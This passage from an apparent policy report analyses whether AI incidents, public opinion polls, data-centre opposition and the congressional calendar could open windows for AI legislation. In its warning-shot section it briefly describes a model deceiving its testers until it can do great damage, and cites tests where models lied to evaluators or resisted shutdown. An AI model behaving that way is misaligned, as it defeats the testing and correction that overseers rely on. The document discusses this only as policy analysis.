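The pattern may have changed since 2014. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Mass shootings lead to widening divide on state gun policies* reports that New York's Democratic legislature tightened its gun laws within a month of a gunman killing ten people at a Buffalo grocery store in May 2022, and that Illinois passed new restrictions after the Independence Day parade shooting that year. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that advocates of stricter laws had become better organised and would be ready with specific policies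 whenever the subject made news. If that explains the change, the groups on each side and the party in power are worth checking first when an event occurs.

### How long a law takes

The table below starts the clock when the American public learned of the event, or at the most public moment of a slow collapse.

| Event | Clock starts | Federal law | Signed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects | 15 July 1962 | Drug amendments | 10 October 1962 | 3 |
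| Enron's bankruptcy | 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 July 2002 | 8 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 18 August 1990 | 17 |
| 2008 financial crash | 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 21 July 2010 | 22 |
| Grand Canyon air collision | 30 June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act | 23 August 1958 | 26 |
| Equifax data breach | 7 September 2017 | No comprehensive statute | | |
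| Cambridge Analytica scandal | 17 March 2018 | No comprehensive statute | | |

Among the five successes, the median gap is 17 months. A forecaster who allowed only a year would have scored three of these laws as false alarms.

The measured time between an incident and a law can change a lot with the start date. The West German manufacturer of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, withdrew it in November 1961. Almost eight months later, the *Washington Post* reported how a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. The law came nearly eleven months after the withdrawal, but only about three months after the article.

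The thalidomide law was quick partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill in Congress. The bill was mainly about high prices and drugs that didn't work. The final law dropped most of the price measures but made companies prove that their drugs were effective, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. So a law that follows an event may address the problem its sponsors already had in mind. Similarly, when users of the chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real women and children in late 2025, the British technology secretary promised to bring an existing law into force, according to TIME.

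In two of the five cases, a second shock came while a bill or proposal was waiting. The Senate Banking Committee approved Senator Paul Sarbanes's accounting bill on 18 June 2002, a week before the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a fraud of nearly $4 billion, and the full Senate then passed the bill 97 to 0. Two more collisions between airliners and military jets, in April and May 1958, came shortly before Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency. Observers have reason to keep watching a finished bill after it stalls, since the next event may matter more than the first.

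The failures got plenty of attention. Equifax, a credit bureau, lost personal data on about 147 million people. Congress responded in May 2018 by making credit freezes free, in a law that mainly loosened rules on banks. Read literally, the outcome scale gives this a 5 because it is a statute, but the score is much lower if the question is whether Congress passed a general data-security law. Both the subject of the outcome and the deadline have to be fixed in advance.

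Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg for two days, and the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and imposed an enforceable order. California passed a privacy law within 15 weeks of the first reports, because campaigners had already written a ballot initiative and agreed to withdraw it in return for legislation. In Congress, bills for a national privacy law ran into disputes over whether to preempt state laws like California's and whether to let individuals sue.

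Lists like this one are a biased sample. People usually start with an important law and look for the event behind it, so they miss the events that led to nothing. Even the two failures in the table are famous, and few people remember the large breaches at Yahoo and Marriott in the same years as missed chances. The table's five successes and two failures therefore don't show that five events in seven lead to a statute. Estimating that rate would require a list of every event that met Birkland's definition on the day it happened, and for most subjects nobody has compiled one. Luca and colleagues did so for guns, and found that the apparent effect of events was much smaller on laws than on bills.

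### What AI incident counts measure

Two public databases might supply such a list for AI. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, and human editors review them. By mid-November 2026, the numbers it assigns to incidents had reached 1828. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022.

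The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, builds it automatically from news. An "incident" is an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it plausibly could have. Language models sort roughly 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep about ten, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Stanford HAI reports that monthly entries peaked at 435 in January 2026.

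The monitor's hazard category is very broad. Of the 17 entries at the top of its list in early December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were only warnings, including Elon Musk talking about human extinction, the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes, and Denmark's central bank discussing cyber risks. An official speech about AI can therefore raise the count, so treating the monitor as a sign separate from political attention partly counts that attention twice.

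The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long scandal can look like several incidents. For example, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and the monitor listed the case again with the date 2 December 2026.

The AI Incident Database has a different weakness, since its counts can rise when a search turns up older incidents. Its editors assigned 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 108 in the following three months, according to Atherton's next roundup. The numbering implies about 109 between February and April 2026. Between May and July, the editors assigned 148. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo prompted a deliberate search through older local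 coverage there. At least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase on the previous quarter, and some other entries dated from 2020 and 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate the three things that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

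*reports* = *exposure* × *harm rate* × *share reported*

Suppose exposure, meaning how much people use AI systems, grows by 30 per cent in a year, and the share of cases that journalists and editors pick up rises by 20 per cent. Reports then grow by 56 per cent (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) even if the systems are no more dangerous. The AI Incident Database grew by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, so modest growth in use and reporting could account for all of it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which fits growing coverage of AI in general but doesn't show that harm per use is falling.

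Incident data for self-driving cars can be checked against official records. California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision and the miles they drive, while the AI Incident Database relies mostly on the media. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025. More than half the months had none, and reports lagged events by an average of 170 days. A delay that long makes such a series nearly useless as a leading indicator, even though news of a single crash reaches officials within hours.

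Abraham and colleagues borrow a remedy from epidemiology. Health agencies often lack reliable case numbers, so they place an outbreak in a phase and match their response to it. The AI version has six phases for each type of incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated, with incidents growing faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated, with a steady high rate.
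5. Endemic and mitigated, with a lower rate and less severe harm.
6. Rare and mitigated.

Abraham and colleagues' procedure corrects incident counts for reporting delays, divides them by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention using Google search trends. Statistical models then look for changes of phase. Abraham and colleagues judged the models inadequate by themselves and recommend that a panel of experts declare the phase with the models' help. Exposure is often hard to measure. For deepfakes, they had to use the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which is a poor measure of how many fraudsters use the tools.

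Phase declarations could still help detect windows, because a committee can act on a declared move from "rare" to "rapid expansion". But such a declaration could also create the attention it was supposed to measure. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 blog post by the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline reported what a "study" had found.

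For now, types of incident are more useful to follow than totals. TIME found that reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of the total, some come and go, and others shrink. A rise in a theme that an organised group already campaigns on, such as harm to children, is more informative than a rise in the total. The numbers should also be saved on the day they are read. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years keep changing, so a test that uses today's figure for 2024 relies on information nobody had in 2024.

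### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who worry about catastrophic AI often talk about a "warning shot", an AI incident bad enough to convince people that something far worse could happen but small enough to recover from. Some of them expect one to bring serious regulation. They point to aviation, drugs and finance, where laws followed disasters, and argue that visible harm would persuade officials who find the present warnings speculative. They also reason that a real disaster should do more than the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which set off a burst of policymaking.

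Others call this wishful thinking. The most dangerous systems might never fail on a small scale first, since a model capable of deceiving its testers could pass every test until it was able to do great damage. If a smaller incident does happen, the company can describe it as misuse or a bug, fix that one fault and carry on. Hoping for a warning shot also gives people a reason to put off work they could do now.

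Research on focusing events partly supports both positions. The optimists' examples come from the biased list of successes, but the gun study shows that shocking events reliably lead to more bills, and an AI disaster would probably do the same. The sceptics are right to doubt that more bills would lead to binding change. Even if a law did pass, a gap of 17 months is long enough in AI that the law might be written around systems companies had already replaced.

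The lack of response to tests in which models lied to evaluators or resisted shutdown is weak evidence about how Congress would respond to a disaster, though sceptics sometimes cite these tests as warning shots that changed nothing. Most such tests aren't focusing events under Birkland's definition, because they harm nobody outside the laboratory and specialists know about them long before the public does.

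The argument about blame is stronger. The *Exxon Valdez* spill involved one ship, one owner and a visible slick. An AI incident may involve the company that trained the model, another that built a product on it and the person who used it, and each can plausibly blame the others. The explanation officials repeat in the first few weeks is an early sign of what they will do. If they blame a criminal user, the response will probably be a prosecution, but if they blame how the company trained or released the model, oversight is at least a possible remedy.

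It also matters who would mobilise. Parents whose children came to harm after using chatbots resemble the fishing communities in Alaska, since they have a concentrated loss and a company to hold responsible. A near miss involving loss of control over an advanced system might have no victims, and the people most alarmed would be researchers. Their nearest counterparts in Birkland's comparison are the earthquake scientists, who won a federal research and preparedness programme but no national building code. AI researchers would also face an industry with a strong interest in the outcome, which the earthquake scientists mostly didn't.

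Repeated incidents could strengthen the case for policy change or make people less responsive. The air collisions of 1958 strengthened the case that the Grand Canyon disaster had opened, because a specific proposal was already waiting. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* connects the COVID-19 pandemic, with its flood of information, misinformation and polarisation, to what it calls "narrative numbing". If audiences have become harder to move, people may get used to a long series of medium-sized AI incidents. *During Disaster* addresses a related gap in the theory, the treatment of prolonged crises, which many AI harms resemble more than they resemble a plane crash.

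A warning shot could also open a window for looser rules. After a school shooting, Florida's legislators concluded that schools needed more guns. If a foreign government used AI to attack an American power grid, many members of Congress might conclude that the country needed stronger AI sooner and that safety rules were delaying it.

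## Public attention and what polls can show

Legislators deciding how to respond to an AI incident will want to know how many voters care about it. Polls measure both opinion, which is what people think about an issue, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. People often confuse the two. In the United States in 2026, most people were critical of how fast AI was developing, but almost nobody named AI as the country's main problem.

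### Opinion and salience

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) chose "too quickly". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

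Other pollsters found similar results. In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same week, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new regulations.

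Each month, the polling company Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The closest one to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". It stood at 1 per cent in April, August and September 2026 and below half a per cent in the other six months from January to September. In September, Gallup recorded 30 per cent for the government and poor leadership, 13 per cent for the cost of living and 10 per cent for immigration.

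Questions that show people a list fall between these extremes. Gallup published one on 29 October, just before the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest, and that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. According to EconoTimes, 30 per cent of registered voters called the construction of data centres, the item closest to AI, extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 per cent for Iran.

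Two surveys from the spring limited how many issues people could choose. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts what Congress's top priority should be.

| Question | Asked of | AI or data centres | For comparison |
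|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too quickly? | Adults, September | 64% | |
| Is AI among the most important issues in your vote? | Adults, October | 35% | Economy 85% |
| Is data-centre construction extremely important to your vote? | Registered voters, October | 30% | Iran 47% |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Congressional staff, April | 6% | Inflation 93% |
| What should be Congress's top priority? | Likely voters, May | 1% | Government corruption 15% |
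| What is the country's most important problem? | Adults, September | 1% | Immigration 10% |

The share of people who express concern about AI falls when a poll makes them choose between issues. Respondents can say that AI is moving too fast without ranking it against anything else, but to name it as the top priority they have to pass over prices and healthcare. Elected officials also have to choose between issues, because each bill takes committee time from another. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies do best on subjects that voters ignore, since a politician who sides with the industry loses few votes. If he is right, a 64 per cent majority that isn't paying attention is little threat to an AI company.

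Small differences in poll wording matter too. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) cites the same poll but gives the wording as "extremely important". It also reports 50 per cent for the economy on a question that did use "extremely important". Charting the two figures together would wrongly show a collapse in concern about the economy.

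Gallup's open question mixes how important an issue is with how badly things are going, as Christopher Wlezien (2005) pointed out in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. Only 10 per cent of Americans named an economic problem in January 2020, compared with 77 per cent in November 2008, but people hadn't stopped caring about the economy. Gallup's categories also split up concerns about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job. If Gallup had called, he might have said "jobs", and his answer would have gone under unemployment. Someone complaining about smartphones, on the other hand, could end up in the technology category. So 1 per cent is a fair measure of how few people think of AI first, but a poor estimate of how many worry about it.

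Pew Research Center (2026) found no sign of hidden demand either. In July it asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, and fewer than 4 per cent named AI. In an Associated Press poll of people voting in November, reported in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

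Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Pew Research Center found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In their work on guns, Luca and colleagues suggested that parties legislate on issues where voters trust them. If so, neither party has much reason to act first on AI, although the issue is open to either party that wants it. Ortutay and Sanders report 67 per cent disapproval of President Trump on AI, but 64 per cent disapproved of his performance overall in a later AP-NORC poll, so most people were probably rating the president in general rather than his handling of AI.

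### How large a change has to be

Because AI starts near zero on Gallup's question, a small rise could be an early warning or just noise. The standard error of the difference between two polls is:

*SE* = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. For a rise from 1 to 3 per cent with 1,000 respondents each time, *SE* is 0.62 points, so the 2-point rise is 3.2 standard errors. Statisticians usually treat a change of more than about 2 standard errors as unlikely to be chance.

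That figure makes the poll look more precise than it is, for two reasons. First, Gallup weights its respondents to match the population, which makes the results less precise than those of a simple random sample. In July 2026 it interviewed 1,200 adults and gave a margin of error of 4 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of that size. The square of the ratio between these margins, called the design effect, is about 2, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 600 people. Second, Gallup rounds to whole points. A published 1 per cent can be anywhere from 0.5 to just under 1.5, and a published 3 per cent anywhere from 2.5 to just under 3.5.

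| What "1% to 3%" could mean | Standard errors, simple sample | With a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49% to 2.5%, the smallest possible rise | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Exactly 1% to exactly 3% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% to 3.49%, the largest possible rise | 4.8 | 3.4 |

One reading of 3 per cent is therefore worth noticing but not enough to act on, while two in a row are much stronger evidence. If the share had been 1 per cent for nine months and then 3 per cent for two, with 1,000 people in each poll, the difference would be about 3.6 standard errors even after allowing for the design effect. An observer can learn nothing from a change from 1 to 2 per cent, and a change from "less than half a per cent" to 1 per cent can result from a single respondent's answer.

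The same reasoning applies to questions on which AI scores higher. In AP-NORC's October poll, 35 per cent called AI important to their vote, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. The margin for a difference between two such polls is 3.9 × √2, or about 5.5 points, so the next reading would have to exceed 40 per cent to show a rise.

Big shocks can quickly change the answers to Gallup's question. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under half a per cent in February 2026 to 5 per cent in March and 8 per cent in April, after the fighting with Iran began. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10 to 20 per cent between January and February, then fell to 8 per cent by May. Changes that large are obvious without a formula, and those caused by an AI disaster on that scale would be too. The arithmetic is for detecting concern that builds slowly without a disaster.

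Public attention is also limited, so an issue can lose it even if the problem has not improved. In early September 2001, 39 per cent of Americans named an economic problem. A month later, after the terrorist attacks, 20 per cent did. A war or a recession could draw attention away from AI in the same way, and an observer who looked only at the AI figure would misread the cause of the drop.

Salience can also rise too late to be useful. The share of people naming any economic problem rose from 24 per cent in early June 2002 to 40 per cent in late July, the weeks in which WorldCom admitted its fraud and Congress finished the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The bill had left committee before most of that rise, and the falling stock market probably explains some of it. Gallup (2022) found that 55 per cent of voters called gun policy extremely important in June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 21 people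 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Congress passed a gun law that month, so an advocate would have had a few weeks to use the attention. By October the share had fallen 17 points, perhaps because people felt that the law had dealt with the problem or because news coverage had shifted to other topics.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described this rise and fall in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about whether Americans would stay interested in the environment. Downs argued that many domestic problems go through five stages:

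1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and may be severe, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Usually after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that large groups, perhaps including themselves, benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
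4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue reaches stage two.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Any agencies and programmes that the government created in the meantime usually carry on.

Downs expected only issues with three features to follow this path: the problem hurt a minority much more than most people, the arrangements causing it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem was not exciting enough to stay in the news. AI in 2026 fits the first two fairly well. The third is doubtful, since new models and new scares keep appearing. Downs thought the environment would fade more slowly than most issues, partly because pollution is visible, threatens nearly everyone and can be blamed on a small number of rich companies.

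*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by comparing Gallup's record of public concern with the dates on which the American federal government created, reorganised or abolished its agencies. In most policy areas, organisational change was greatest at or near the peak of public attention. This matters for the outcome scale, because a new agency is harder to undo than a hearing and goes on producing rules and reports after the public has lost interest. It also suggests that a proposal for a new institution should be designed before attention peaks, so that it is ready to put forward at the peak.

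The test has limits as a forecasting tool. It covers subjects big enough to have both a Gallup record and a set of federal agencies, and AI is not one of them. A peak is also easy to identify only afterwards, so an observer in stage two can't tell whether attention will double or has already begun to fall.

Public opinion can stay stable while attention changes. In Pew's series on whether Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the "more concerned" share rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The politics of AI changed a great deal in those years, but anyone using the series to time a bill would have seen only the 2023 rise.

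### Faster measures

Monthly polls are slow, so researchers also use records that people and institutions leave every day.

Search volume is the quickest measure of public attention. Google Trends reports how often people search for a term as a share of all searches, scaled so that the highest point in the chosen period is 100. Jonathan Mellon's *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?* (2013) compared search data with Gallup's open question and found usable measures for four American issues: fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. AI was not one of them, and search data may not work as well for it because people search for "ChatGPT" mostly to use it. Searches for "ChatGPT" dipped in the summer of 2023, when schools and universities were on holiday, but that is not evidence that concern about AI policy fell. Terms such as "AI regulation" or "data center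 water" are closer to political interest, but people search for them so rarely that the figures are noisy.

The scores can also mislead because they are scaled to the highest week in the series. Suppose a week in March scores 50, and a week in October then has twice as many searches as the previous peak. October becomes the new 100, and March drops to 25 even though its searches haven't changed. Tracking a search term therefore requires downloading the whole series again each time or comparing the term with a second, stable one.

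News volume is the other common measure, and its most useful form is the media storm. *Two Faces of Media Attention* (Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave, 2014) defines this as a sudden, lasting surge that takes up a large share of the news. Coverage has to rise by at least 150 per cent, fill at least a fifth of the front page and continue for at least a week. This test works better for a single story than for AI as a whole. A subject with 2 per cent of the front page could triple and still be far short of a fifth, while a subject that is always in the news, as AI now is, seldom rises by 150 per cent. The story to track would be something like one lawsuit over a child's death.

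The tone of coverage provides information that its volume doesn't, as it did for nuclear power. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of AI, ethics and jobs had grown in the later years. Repeating the analysis for the years since ChatGPT would show whether pessimism now outweighs optimism, which is closer to what Baumgartner and Jones tracked than the total amount of coverage.

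Mentions of AI in legislatures show whether officials are paying attention to it. Stanford HAI's AI Index counts these mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. Its 2025 edition reported 1,889 for 2024, up 21 per cent from 1,557 in 2023 and about nine times the number in 2016. Some mentions may have little to do with oversight, such as when a member praises a local AI company. The figures also appear only once a year, months after the events, so they can describe a trend but are nearly useless for noticing a window in time to act on it.

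### Whether the public leads Congress

These measures are leading indicators only if legislators respond to the public. Legislators and the public could instead be following the same news, or the public could be following legislators. Researchers test this by predicting attention in Congress from its recent levels, then checking whether adding recent public or media attention improves the prediction. They also check whether recent attention in Congress improves predictions of public or media attention.

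*Who Leads? Who Follows?* (Barberá et al., 2019) used the topics that members of Congress and various groups of the public discussed on Twitter in 2013 and 2014 to study whether legislators lead or follow public attention. Legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, even after allowing for the news media. They responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. If that holds for AI, a jump in concern among Republican voters would matter more than a jump in the national average while Republicans control the relevant committees.

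*The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun, Vliegenthart and Hardy, 2017) compared *New York Times* coverage with congressional hearings and found that coverage during a media storm did more to produce hearings than the same amount of coverage spread thinly. This fits the friction model, in which weak signals get no response.

Jones and Baumgartner (2004), in *Representation and Agenda Setting*, found that the subjects of hearings matched the public's priorities closely, while the subjects of laws matched them less well. Schiff's time-series work also linked public discussion of AI to officials' attention, except on ethical questions. A rise in salience is therefore reasonable evidence that hearings are coming, but much weaker evidence that a law will follow.

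Legislators' beliefs about the public also matter, because Kingdon's national mood is something officials perceive. In Punchbowl's April 2026 survey, only 7 per cent of senior Democratic staff and 5 per cent of Republican staff put AI and data centres among voters' top three issues. They had read the public correctly, since Navigator's figure the following month was 1 per cent. If the staff figure rose before Gallup's did, it would still be a useful sign, because staff decide which bills get attention.

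### Data centres and the ballot

Concern about AI turned into votes in 2026 over the data centres that run it. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 per cent opposed one in their community and 21 per cent supported one.

Opposition to data centres grew during the year. Caldwell (2026) reports that in January, 39 per cent of Americans thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4 per cent mostly good, while 38 per cent thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6 per cent mostly good. By September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), people were more worried about AI's environmental effects than a year earlier. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported a similar trend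 in July. Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?*, a release from a Republican polling firm, found that opposition had risen most among suburban women, Midwesterners and people aged 30 to 54, rather than among those living closest to construction. This suggests that the opposition is not only from neighbours objecting to noise.

Politicians responded by campaigning on data centres, which took up by far the largest share of the AI policies on candidates' websites, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In Texas, the Democratic candidate for governor, Gina Hinojosa, attacked the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, over them. Abbott had promoted the state as a global centre for AI the year before, but during the campaign he made Texas the second state to pause data-centre construction. A governor's order like that scores 4 on the outcome scale, and this one came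 from a governor whose party generally favours building.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

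These results are better evidence than a poll because they changed what companies may build. But the towns weren't a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry enough to organise, so opponents would be expected to win nearly everywhere even if the country were evenly divided. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 per cent of people with an opinion were opposed, which would be enough to win most local votes anywhere. Voting on a question that is already on the ballot also takes little effort, so the number of places that put one there is a better sign of how strongly people feel than the margin of victory. That number is also known months before the election.

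The important question for AI oversight is whether this opposition to data centres will spread to AI models. It could, because local campaigners have members, lists of supporters and experience of beating large companies, some of which also develop frontier AI. People can also see data centres and know whom to blame for them, and Downs thought these features would keep the public interested in environmental issues. Under the theory of policy monopolies, a success in one venue makes the next one easier.

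The case against is that complaints about data centres and concerns about AI oversight have different remedies. A town can refuse a building permit, and a state can make data centres pay for their own power lines, without anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities. If companies agree to cover the electricity costs, much of the coalition may consider the problem solved. Federal legislators could also use the moment to pass a law that speeds up construction by overriding local objections. Environmental harm from AI motivates people most, but Labow's figures show that the two parties disagree about it more than they do about keeping AI under human control.

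If concern about data centres spreads to AI models, the shift should be visible early. Groups that formed to fight data centres would start testifying on bills about AI models, and candidates' websites would list safety testing next to electricity prices. Gallup's technology category would probably move later, if at all, since someone angry about an electricity bill will most likely tell Gallup about the cost of living. Gallup's September 2026 interviews began on September 1, so most probably took place before the warnings from AI companies' leaders later that month.

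## Bills, calendars and elections

Local opponents of data centres won in November 2026 partly because a ballot measure has a fixed date that campaigners can organise towards. Congress also works to fixed dates, and most of its calendar is public years ahead. Anyone can use it to see when members could act on AI, though not whether they will.

### Windows that open on schedule

Kingdon also described policy windows that recur, such as those opened by budgets and the renewal of expiring programmes, though people often take him to mean that windows open by accident. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998), the Canadian political scientist Michael Howlett examined how common recurring windows are and sorted windows into four types. The last column applies these types to AI.

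| Type | What opens it | Example for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Routinised political | A scheduled event, such as an election, a budget or a renewal date | The annual defence authorisation |
| Discretionary political | A politician who chooses the moment | A committee chair schedules a vote on an AI bill |
| Spillover problem | A window already open on a related subject | A child-safety bill picks up rules for chatbots |
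| Random problem | An accident or crisis | An AI system causes a blackout |

Howlett tracked how often members of Canada's federal Parliament raised particular subjects, and compared the increases with elections, budgets and other events that might explain them. Scheduled windows were more common than random ones. Someone who watches only for disasters will therefore miss most of the times when officials are open to a new subject.

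These figures measure attention and don't show which windows lead to laws. A budget comes every year but leaves out most subjects, so scheduled windows may be common and still be less useful than crises. Canada is also a favourable place to look for regularity, because its governing party usually controls the House of Commons and sets out its plans in a speech at the start of each session. No single office in Washington has that much control over the agenda.

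John Keeler (1993) argued in *Opening the Window for Reform* that governments manage unusually large reforms after a big electoral mandate, a severe crisis, or both. A landslide lets the winners say that the public authorised their programme, gives them the seats to pass it, and fills their own benches with members who are impatient for results. A crisis creates urgency and fear of what will happen if the government does nothing. Franklin Roosevelt had both a mandate and a crisis in 1933. Lyndon Johnson had the mandate in 1965, when Democrats held more than two-thirds of each chamber, and that Congress passed Medicare and the Voting Rights Act within a few months. The argument probably looks stronger than it is, because historians tend to forget large majorities that did little.

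### From introduction to signature

An American bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Most bills never get out of committee. A committee that wants to proceed usually holds hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The majority party's leaders decide whether the chamber will vote on the bill. The other chamber then has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it.

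| Stage | Who decides | Bills left, out of 100 introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Any member | 100 |
| Committee approval | The committee chair, then the committee | Fewer than 10 |
| Passage by at least one chamber | The majority's leaders, then the chamber | About 5 |
| Enactment | Both chambers and the president | About 2 |

The 117th Congress (2021–22) enacted 362 laws from 15,000 introduced bills, and the 118th (2023–24), the most recent complete Congress, enacted 274 from 16,000. All of these counts are approximate.

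Introduction is therefore a very weak sign that a bill will become law. Committee approval is a much better one, since roughly one approved bill in four becomes law, about ten times the rate for all introduced bills. That figure overstates the chances of controversial bills, because many of the laws it counts rename post offices or settle other minor, undisputed matters. It can also understate the chance that a bill's text becomes law, because text from a bill that dies is often enacted as part of a larger one.

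The chances of different AI bills becoming law are linked, because the same few leaders decide which bills the House votes on. Suppose that House committees have approved 11 AI bills and that none has reached the floor. If each bill had an independent one-in-four chance of becoming law, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96 per cent. But if the leaders prefer to keep AI off the floor, all 11 bills stop at once. The 11 approvals are therefore closer to one sign that the window is opening than to eleven, and the people to watch are the Speaker and the majority leader.

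The Senate has an obstacle of its own. Senators can block a vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. Certain budget bills are exempt, but their provisions must have more than an incidental effect on the budget. (House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into such a bill in 2025, and the Senate took it out.)

Some bills avoid the filibuster because nobody opposes them. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Such blocked attempts are common and are weak evidence of how close a bill is to 60 votes. Sponsors often expect the objection and want their opponents to make it in public.

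Finally, the president can veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It has overridden only about 7 per cent of ordinary vetoes since 1789.

### Must-pass bills and the end of a Congress

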